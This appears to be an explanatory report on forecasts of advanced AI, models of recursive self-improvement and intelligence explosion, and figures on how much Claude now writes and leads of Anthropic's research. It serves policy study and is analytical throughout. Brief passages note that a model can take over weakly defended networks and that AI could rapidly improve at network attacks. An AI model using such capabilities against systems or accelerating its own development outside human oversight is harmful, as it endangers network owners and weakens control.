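The first row concerns one kind of work at one company, so an automated coder could exist while AI systems still did badly in most offices. The 90th-percentile definition covers every non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that AI hasn't mastered is enough to delay the date. If there were 100 occupations and AI had an independent 99% chance of mastering each by 2035, the chance of mastering all 100 by then would be only about 37% (0.99^100). In reality the chances are linked, since a better model helps in many jobs at once, but requiring every occupation still makes the date later.

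In AI Impacts' survey, wording alone changed forecasts by decades. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could also take over every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Respondents put the date for occupations 56 years later, and Portfolio reports that the researchers do not fully understand why. In the previous round, the gap was 69 years, with tasks at 2047 and occupations at 2116, according to figures in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Neither date is very reliable as a point estimate, but forecasts moved earlier under both wordings.

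Differing definitions don't explain the whole spread. The institute's AGI is in some ways easier to reach than AI Impacts' milestone, because it leaves out physical work and may cost five times as much as a human worker, yet its central date is eight years later. The clearest evidence of real disagreement comes from a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI, which recruited 421 forecasters mainly through X and its own newsletter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. AI Impacts' respondents said 2042. Both groups were asked about the same milestone at about the same time, so the twelve-year difference comes mostly from who answered.

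Under a looser definition, people disagree even about what exists today. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% said such a system already exists and another 44% expected it within five years. But 52% also thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, and some respondents may have interpreted "a wide range" far more generously than others.

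Wording can also change what a percentage means. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticizes an earlier question that asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The institute reported the answers as probabilities. Someone certain that progress would be moderate, but who expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would be counted as giving rapid progress a 25% chance. The AGI question avoids this error by asking for the probability of a majority, but it still depends on how future panelists judge the evidence.

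### How earlier forecasts turned out

Experts have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's post *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, about five years early. The error is less dramatic in absolute terms, because, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the post, the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

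The panel's forecast for METR's 80% time horizon became outdated almost as quickly. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

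The experts also gave a 50% chance that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters gave the same chance by 2028. GPT-6 Astra may already have reached it. If its reported 40 hours is a 50% horizon, its 80% horizon would be about eight hours, because 50% horizons are usually about five times as long as 80% horizons. That estimate is too rough to confirm this, but the experts' date of 2030 now looks late.

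The AI Digest's forecasters did better on benchmarks in 2025, perhaps because many of them follow AI closely. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
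| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Many of them assumed that revenue would grow two to three times a year from an outdated figure, but it grew nearly fivefold. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later. A year of benchmark scores was not enough to tell which group was right about the longer term, partly because some people who expect human-level machines later also expect high scores but doubt that they mean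 much for real work.

AI 2027 forecast faster progress on SWE-bench Verified than occurred. In April 2025, it predicted that the best score on the benchmark would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year. The score rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain, and the record was still below 85% at the end of the year. OpenAI later audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had faulty tests that reject correct answers. Those faults could keep a model from legitimately scoring much above 84%, but they cannot explain a score ten points lower.

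The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress ran at roughly 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, across all its measurable predictions for 2025. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario and its valuation was behind. In August 2026 the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, but the two estimates are not fully comparable because it had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. It also admitted clear misses, including a prediction that China would by then have merged its AI projects under state direction. In November, based on METR's estimate, it placed the speed-up from AI-assisted research five months ahead of the scenario.

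The forecasters graded their own work, though they published the individual results so that others can check them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's announcement, presents the scenario as a fast case rather than their central forecast, and puts their median forecasts later. The 65% pace therefore overstates how wrong they were about what they thought most likely.

Their medians have moved a great deal since then. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that a new model in December 2025 put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous one. By April 2026 Kokotajlo's date had moved more than a year closer, and in November Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Good forecasters should change their forecasts when evidence arrives, but three large revisions within a year, in both directions,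 are a reason to expect another.

Broader forecasts about AI also have a mixed record. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 graded predictions since 2018. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, four as undecided and one as clearly wrong. The wrong prediction, that open-source models would fade, matters for preparation because models that anyone can download have stayed within months of the frontier.

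### What the public expects

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, members of the public expected slower long-run progress than experts did. Their median date for a model that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. Their short-term forecast was closer to that of the experts. They expected models to complete 3-hour tasks at the same success rate by the end of 2026, while experts expected 3.4 hours. The institute also found that the public's estimate of AI's importance by 2040 had barely changed since the summer of 2025, while superforecasters' estimates had risen noticeably.

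The public sample is weighted to resemble the American population, but it consists largely of unusually engaged people who had taken part in earlier research. Other Americans may have given the question less thought. The public did not always expect the slowest progress. Asked in late 2025 when three companies with at most five employees each would be worth $10 billion or more, the public said 2031, the experts 2032 and the superforecasters 2033.

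Although the public expected slower progress, only 42% thought that AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 63% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought it was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity.

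AI researchers worry too. When AI Impacts asked them for probabilities, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The public is far more pessimistic if "somewhat likely" means anything close to an even chance, but poll respondents may mean much less by it, so the two results are hard to compare.

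YouGov's questions did not specify a date, so people who fear losing control of AI may be thinking of 2100 and not want a new agency in 2027. The questions also did not measure how much people would give up for protection. Fewer than 1% of Americans name technology as the country's top problem, which suggests that the worry is widespread but not pressing. That figure had still not risen by August 2026, which Lifland and colleagues call their biggest predictive error. A government that waits for voters to demand preparation may therefore wait a long time, even though most voters already think the danger is real.

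### Using a wide spread of forecasts

The first step is to choose the milestone that matters for the decision. A forecast of when AI will outperform the best lawyers is of little use to a government worried about attacks on company networks. Claude Mythos Preview showed that a model can take over a weakly defended network before an automated coder or AGI exists.

Once forecasts concern the same milestone, a policymaker should combine their probabilities and not their dates. Suppose that one group gives a dangerous capability a 50% chance of arriving within two years and another gives it 2%. A policymaker who thinks the first group has a 30% chance of being right gets

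0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.164

or about 16%. Trusting the first group only 10% still gives about 7%. The numbers are invented, but disagreement of this size is real. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts in AI forecasting gave a 20% chance that six years of progress would be compressed into two, while superforecasters gave 8%. Averaging two groups' dates would produce a year somewhere in the middle that neither group considers likely, and the early risk would disappear from view.

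The early part of the distribution matters most for measures with long lead times. The institute's experts' answers imply a roughly 20% chance that AGI arrives by 2039. If a treaty or agency takes ten years to become effective, even someone who accepts this slow forecast has to decide on it by 2029 for it to work by 2039. Whether a 20% chance justifies the cost depends on the measure and the harm it would prevent.

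Plans for advanced AI also need to allow for it arriving late. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not, and warns against plans that need more time than that as well as plans that fail if the crucial events come later. An emergency programme that spends its whole budget in 2027, for example, would have no money left if those events came later.

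Forecasters' interests are a reason to discount their predictions somewhat. An AI company that is raising money benefits when investors expect rapid progress, and the AI Futures Project, which wants AI development paused or slowed, has a stronger case if danger is close. But the people with the strongest interests often have the best information, and AI Impacts' respondents, who are further from the leading companies, see less of what happens inside them. It makes sense to rely less on the overall judgement of forecasters with strong interests and more on the data they publish, especially when outsiders can check it.

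Past forecasts erred in different directions, so no single correction fits them all. Forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue were mostly too low, the AI 2027 scenario was too fast, and forecasts of real work appear to have been much too optimistic, judging by Naam's figures from inside AI companies. As a crude test, a policymaker could assume that the November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher is off by as much as AI 2027 was early on, with progress at 65% of the expected pace. The researcher expected at the end of 2027, 13 months away, would then take 20 months and arrive in July 2028. Inspectors that a government decided to hire in November 2026 would still be in training at that point.

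## How AI that does AI research could speed up its own progress

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could then design machines even better than itself, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Most later claims about recursive self-improvement build on this argument.

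AI that can design better AI does not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. Suppose a machine needs 30 days of research to find an improvement that makes its successor 10% faster at research. If the next improvement of the same size takes 20% more work, the successor needs about 33 days, and each later generation takes longer still. If it takes only 5% more work, the successor needs about 29 days. Progress speeds up only if research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the next discovery.

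Feedback loops in which a technology helps improve itself are common. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. Even so, the chip industry has needed more and more research to keep improving at the same pace.

### A model of the loop

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a group of economists led by METR's Tom Cunningham turns this comparison into a condition that AI companies could check against their own data. They start with algorithmic efficiency, A, which rises when developers need less computing to train a model to a given level. Matching GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, took about 700 times less computing in 2026 than in 2019, so A rose about 700-fold.

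Research by people and AI systems produces improvements that raise A, which lets a developer train a more capable model on the same computers. That model then adds to the research effort.

The strength of each step is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more capability leads to 0.3% more improvements a year, that elasticity is 0.3. When one step feeds into the next, their elasticities multiply. If 1% more efficiency raises capability by 2%, it leads through capability to about 0.6% more improvements a year, for a combined elasticity of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

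Existing efficiency also affects new improvements directly. Earlier discoveries may provide ideas for later ones, or leave only the hard ones to find. With I for the improvements found per year and C for capability, the total elasticity E of new improvements to existing efficiency is

E = ε(I, A) + ε(I, C) × ε(C, A)

The growth rate of efficiency is I/A, where A is efficiency and I is the amount it increases per unit of time. When A rises by 1%, I rises by E%, so the growth rate changes by about (E − 1)%. The growth rate therefore increases only if E is greater than 1. If E stays constant, the growth rate is proportional to A^(E − 1).

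Ten doublings of efficiency multiply A by 1,024. The growth rate is then 1,024^(−0.2), or a quarter, of its starting value if E is 0.8, and four times its starting value if E is 1.2. An E below 1 therefore still allows large gains in efficiency, but at a falling rate.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below 1, and the same is true in studies of software. Acceleration in AI therefore depends on the indirect effect, through capability. Good took for granted that this effect would be strong enough.

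### Putting numbers into the condition

To estimate E, Cunningham and colleagues combine staff, AI researchers and computing for experiments into a single research effort, R. Capability now acts through R:

ε(I, A) + ε(I, R) × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

Subtracting the first term from both sides and dividing by 1 − ε(I, A) gives

[ε(I, R) / (1 − ε(I, A))] × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The expression in square brackets is the return to research. While efficiency grows at a steady rate, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The economists assume that efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

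They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), scaled so that ε(R, C) is the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point. They take ε(C, A) to be 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points. The 6.5 comes from the relation between ECI scores and training compute, on the assumption that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which together with a tripling of efficiency should add about 17 points a year, roughly in line with the 14 or so that Epoch measures.

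The condition for the loop to sustain an acceleration is now 1 × 6.5 × (gain per ECI point) > 1, which means one more point has to raise research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). That would give the loop a strength of about 0.56, just over half the strength required. A gain of 15% a point would have raised research effort about ninefold over the same 16 points.

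Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not currently in a self-sustaining acceleration. They call the calculation very rough, and the result changes with the estimate of algorithmic progress. They list several estimates, which give different thresholds if research effort still triples each year:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
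|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the calibration) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% would be enough. But research effort may be growing faster than threefold, because AI companies have been giving AI researchers much more computing power, and faster growth in effort would lower the return.

The fourfold uplift is the weakest input. The economists think it is very likely an overestimate, and the staff gave it in a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. It also describes the productivity of people, who are only part of the research effort. An estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff have a one-third weight in research effort, a fourfold gain in their productivity multiplies total effort by 4^(1/3),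 or about 1.6, which is only 3% per point.

The gain can also be estimated from spending. Older data suggest that one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of an AI researcher. If these copies account for a share S of research spending, the gain per point is between 0.15 × S and 0.3 × S. Even at the higher figure, S would have to be about half for the gain to reach the threshold. No company publishes this share, but it was probably small until AI systems could program on their own.

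The gain per point may also be rising. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and later points may well have been worth more than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last ten points, each of those would have been worth about 15%. As AI takes over more research tasks, each improvement in AI affects more of the work, and the AI companies' own figures on automation have risen steeply. The latest models could therefore be close to the threshold even though the average is below it.

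### Full automation, acceleration and explosion

Full automation of AI research can occur without self-sustaining acceleration, and acceleration can occur without an explosion, although Good treats all three as one event. AI research is fully automatable once AI systems can do all of it as well as people at the same cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power. An explosion, in the economists' strict sense, means that capability becomes infinite in finite time.

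*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines what would happen after full automation if the stock of computers stayed fixed. Its key quantity, r, is the number of times AI software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. By the paper's definition, each doubling of software also doubles the research that AI systems can do. Once AI does all the research, progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. The return to research in the calibration plays the same role as r, and its value of 1 would put a fully automated company exactly on the boundary between acceleration and slowdown.

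Suppose the first doubling of software takes 30 days. With r = 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows from the start, but software still improves about thirtyfold in less than a year. Eth and Davidson very tentatively compare this with the current yearly pace of AI progress, which also includes gains from more and better computers. Even if progress doesn't accelerate, full automation could thus bring a year of very fast progress, starting from systems that can already replace AI researchers. The philosopher Toby Ord also allows that self-improvement may bring important growth without an explosion.

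With r = 3, the following doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Each takes 63% as long as the one before, so all the doublings, though endless in number, would fit into about 81 days. No real computer could do this, because signals take time to travel through hardware and a fixed set of computers can only run so many different programs. The equation gives this result because it keeps r fixed, but r has to fall as software approaches such limits. A policymaker would want to know how far progress gets before r falls below 1, and nobody knows where the limits lie.

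Data on r come from older fields of software. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) found about 0.8 for computer chess, the field with the best data. The plausible ranges were 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision and 0.2 to 3.1 for linear programming, a method of optimization. Eth and Davidson raised such figures to a best guess of 1 to 4 because AI also improves in ways that measures of efficiency miss. They then cut this to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power was growing fast when researchers made the past gains. With r in that range, progress could either accelerate or slow down.

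### Computing power for experiments

The main reason for that cut is that AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests take computing time. If the number of automated researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of computers stays the same, each researcher gets a thousand times less computing time than before.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough good thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of experiments limits total research effort, however many researchers are added. An explosion would then be possible only if discoveries made later ones so much easier that human researchers alone could cause it, and few people believe they do.

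Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, and they examined how far the companies shifted from staff to computing. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that researchers and computing can easily replace each other.

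The second version of the estimate changes only one assumption. It counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model, because experiments on tiny models may reveal little about the largest ones. These larger experiments became more expensive because the best models grew quickly. With the same data, σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that adding researchers doesn't help without more experiments.

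The data are not good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI put about 90% of its development computing that year into experiments and only 10% into final training runs, which would make research computing nine times training computing rather than a third of it. The two figures may define research differently, but a gap this large shows that outsiders know little about research computing, the most important input here.

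Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. But the same algorithms would let a company train a larger or better frontier model, so the number of experiments close to the frontier might not rise. Eth and Davidson accept that small experiments may then become less informative.

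Their stronger reply is that researchers can often predict the behaviour of large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, a fixed ability to predict from small models allows more experiments but doesn't remove the ceiling. The ceiling would keep rising only if AI researchers became steadily better at learning from small experiments, and nobody has shown whether they would.

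Automated researchers could also catch errors before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, or work on prompts and other software that needs little computing power. Some of these savings are limited. If half of all experiments are wasted, avoiding every wasted one only doubles the number of useful ones.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap way to learn more. AI companies could ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the staff alone would achieve little, experiments are already the bottleneck.

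### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Eth and Davidson left open whether past advances in software depended on growing computing power. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found evidence that they did in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train language models by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the best-known improvements from that period. Together, the improvements they tested cut the computing needed by less than a factor of ten. Including published estimates for other improvements, such as better training data, brought the total to less than a factor of 100.

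The rest of the gains seem to appear only in large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced the older LSTM. In the experiments, its advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold for models with modest performance to 29-fold for better ones. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023 gives a gain of about 352-fold from switching to an early transformer. A better balance between model size and training data added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct.

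The study extrapolates from test models with at most 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a modern model's, so a small error in its estimate of how fast the transformer's advantage grows would become a large error in the result. The study also stops in 2023, before the recent gains from reinforcement learning.

If the finding holds, a company with a fixed stock of computers would run out of software improvements sooner than past trends suggest. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more computers. Limits on computing power, including some proposed to slow AI, would then also slow progress in algorithms.

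But researchers may have found algorithms for large models because they expected to have more computers each year. If their supply of computers stopped growing, they would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of it, and automated researchers could do the same. Having a larger fixed supply may also help. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, points out that algorithms that work better at scale can bring larger gains to those with larger computing budgets. A company that automates research with a very large stock of computers might therefore get further than experiments on small models suggest.

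### Data, training time and the work left to people

Cunningham and colleagues cite the argument that most of what researchers count as algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as removing poor text or building new practice tasks. Removing poor text helps only once, but practice tasks are more promising for a self-sustaining loop because AI systems could help design them. Other researchers believe that most new algorithms make better use of the same data, in which case data would limit progress less.

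Each new generation of AI also has to be trained, which can take months. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an acceleration but not prevent it, because developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next training run. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, all the runs together would fit into 20 months. At 75%, they would fit into eight. But each generation would improve less, because developers would be using some of the efficiency gains to shorten training instead of to build better models.

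The work that AI cannot do is a more lasting obstacle, and it limits research just as it limits software releases. If people have to do 10 days' work in a project of 100 days, no increase in AI's speed can bring the project below 10 days. If AI learns to do half of that work, the minimum falls to 5 days. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research with separate terms for efficiency, which gives a company more AI work from the same computers, and capability, which shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. When tasks depend on each other, running more copies of the AI soon stops helping unless that share keeps shrinking.

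In one METR experiment, the benefit of more AI work ran out quickly. AI agents were given the task of speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model whose training people had already made much faster. Human experts cost roughly $2,500 for each further 1% speedup. The agents found some improvements more cheaply, but they made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of computing per run. This is only one task, and better agents may be able to continue for longer, but the result fits the view that today's agents mainly find the easy improvements.

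Large numbers of AI copies also have to work at the same time. Ten researchers usually get less done in a month than one does in ten months, because some steps depend on the results of others. The usual models estimate the chance of an explosion from past growth in research and results. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the difficulty of dividing up research as a reason an explosion might come later than those models suggest.

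### Gains confined to easily checked work

AI could speed up its own progress and still leave most of the economy much as it was. AI systems learn fastest on tasks where a computer can check the result, and much of AI research is like this. For example, a program can measure whether a new algorithm trains a model faster. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms, which are enough for AI to accelerate its own progress, from the broad ones that most paid work requires.

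In a narrow acceleration, software and mathematics might make years of progress within months, while other fields continued at their usual pace. The economists consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. METR's finding that gains were slower on tasks requiring judgment supports this view.

If AI speeds up only a narrow part of AI research, the acceleration may not last. For instance, AI might quickly improve the programs that run a model's calculations on chips. But if those programs already use half of the chips' capacity, perfect ones could only double the speed. Further progress would depend on other parts of the system, such as the model's basic design, where tests are slow and expensive. The acceleration would then end unless AI also learned to do this harder research. It might, because a narrow system could discover a way for models to keep learning while people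 use them, which would help with many other kinds of work.

Even a narrow acceleration could increase the risk of harm. It is easy to check whether an attack on a computer network has worked, so AI could rapidly get better at such attacks while employment and economic growth looked almost normal.

### The loop through revenue and investment

More capable AI earns more money and attracts more investment, which pays for more computers and data, and these make AI more capable. This loop can cause progress to accelerate even when better software alone, on a fixed stock of computers, could not.

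*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models several sectors, each of which can help the others. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the feedback loops through research and the economy are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

Software and hardware research can accelerate together even if neither would accelerate alone. Suppose that a 1% advance in software speeds up software research by 0.7% and hardware research by 0.4%, and that a 1% advance in hardware speeds up hardware research by 0.7% and software research by 0.4%. Neither sector accelerates alone, because 0.7 is below 1. But when both advance by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, so both accelerate. In the general model, acceleration requires the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects to exceed 1, and in this example it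 is 1.1.

In a simulation based on recent AI trends, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same economists in World Commerce Review, states that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough. Automating hardware research counts for about ten times as much per task, because returns to research have diminished much less in hardware.

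These thresholds are low, and some depend on how the model treats bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough, but whether it would is one of the main points in dispute.

The calibration for AI companies can also include money, although Cunningham and colleagues leave this for later work. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year while the ECI has risen about 14 points a year, so revenue has grown about 8% per point. If better capability caused all of this growth, and companies increased their spending on training compute in proportion to revenue, the loop through training compute would have a strength of about 0.08 × 6.5, or 0.5. Adding the 0.56 from research would bring the total slightly above 1.

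This shows that a company could be well below the threshold in its research and still reach it through sales and investment. It is weak evidence that an acceleration has begun, because revenue also rises as customers learn to use existing models, and the 0.56 depends on an uplift estimate that is probably too high.

The loop through money is also slower than the loop through software, because companies have to build chip factories, power plants and data centres. People can also block these projects. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. No company can triple its spending every year for long, because the size of the whole economy limits how much it can spend.

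### Why fast progress is not enough to show acceleration

AI progress can be very fast without being self-sustaining. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) defines the threshold for self-sustaining progress using a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. The number is the extra research productivity that a better model brings to its successors, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Small gains grow from one generation of models to the next if the number is above 1, and fade if it is below 1.

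In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more researchers or buying more computers makes progress faster but leaves this number unchanged. A steep rise in benchmark scores could therefore come from spending alone, and stop when the spending stops growing. Conversely, a company whose number has just passed 1 may not visibly speed up for some time, because each gain takes effect only after the next model is ready.

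That delay also limits how fast progress can accelerate. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and six months between models, a small lead would take at least ten months to double, however many researchers a company had. Improvements that spread between companies can also push the reproduction number for the whole industry above 1 while the number for each company stays below 1, much as software and hardware can accelerate together. An inspector who checked each company separately could therefore miss acceleration across the industry.

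Trends in the ECI or the time horizon cannot show whether the industry is above or below 1. Cunningham and colleagues say it would help most to know how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown since 2024, how research spending is divided between staff, experiments, data and AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI systems produce. AI companies could measure all of these, but they have published only fragments.

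## How much AI has accelerated AI research so far

AI companies have begun to publish figures on AI's role in their own research. The figures cover four things that people often confuse: the share of code that AI writes, the share of research that AI leads, the productivity of researchers, and the pace at which models become more capable. Only the last can show that AI development has accelerated, and it has changed far less than the share of code written by AI.

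### Code and productivity

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic's leaders have claimed 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

A company where Claude writes 80% of the code may produce no more code than before, or several times as much. If an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and now writes 20 while Claude writes 80, output is unchanged. If the engineer still writes 100 and Claude adds 400, output is five times as high. Anthropic is closer to the second case, since its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

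Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of an engineer's time, because it would not have spent that time on this job.

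Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how eight times as much code affects a researcher's total output. If the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, output more than doubles in every model Kwa tried. In a simple illustration, where research output depends on code with a weight of one-third and on all other work with a weight of two-thirds, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^(1/3) = 2. If each new line is worth only half as much as an old one, the factor falls to 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

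Researchers' own estimates are higher. In a March 2026 poll, 130 people in Anthropic's research teams estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues used in their calibration. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

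Weak survey evidence matters more when a safety judgment depends on it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff for its conclusion about automated research with Claude Opus 4.6. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. It criticized the survey's sample size and the level of detail and framing of its questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

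### Work that AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", measured on a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

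Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the share was effectively zero at the start of the year. This is consistent with the more precise baseline of less than 1% in February. The rise from that baseline took about six months. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic's chart goes back to August 2025.

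Ghaffary also writes that Claude collaborates on about 90% of the staff's work. According to Raj, that figure covers all work at AL3 or above, so it includes the 26% that Claude leads. Claude therefore collaborates on, but does not lead, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the work.

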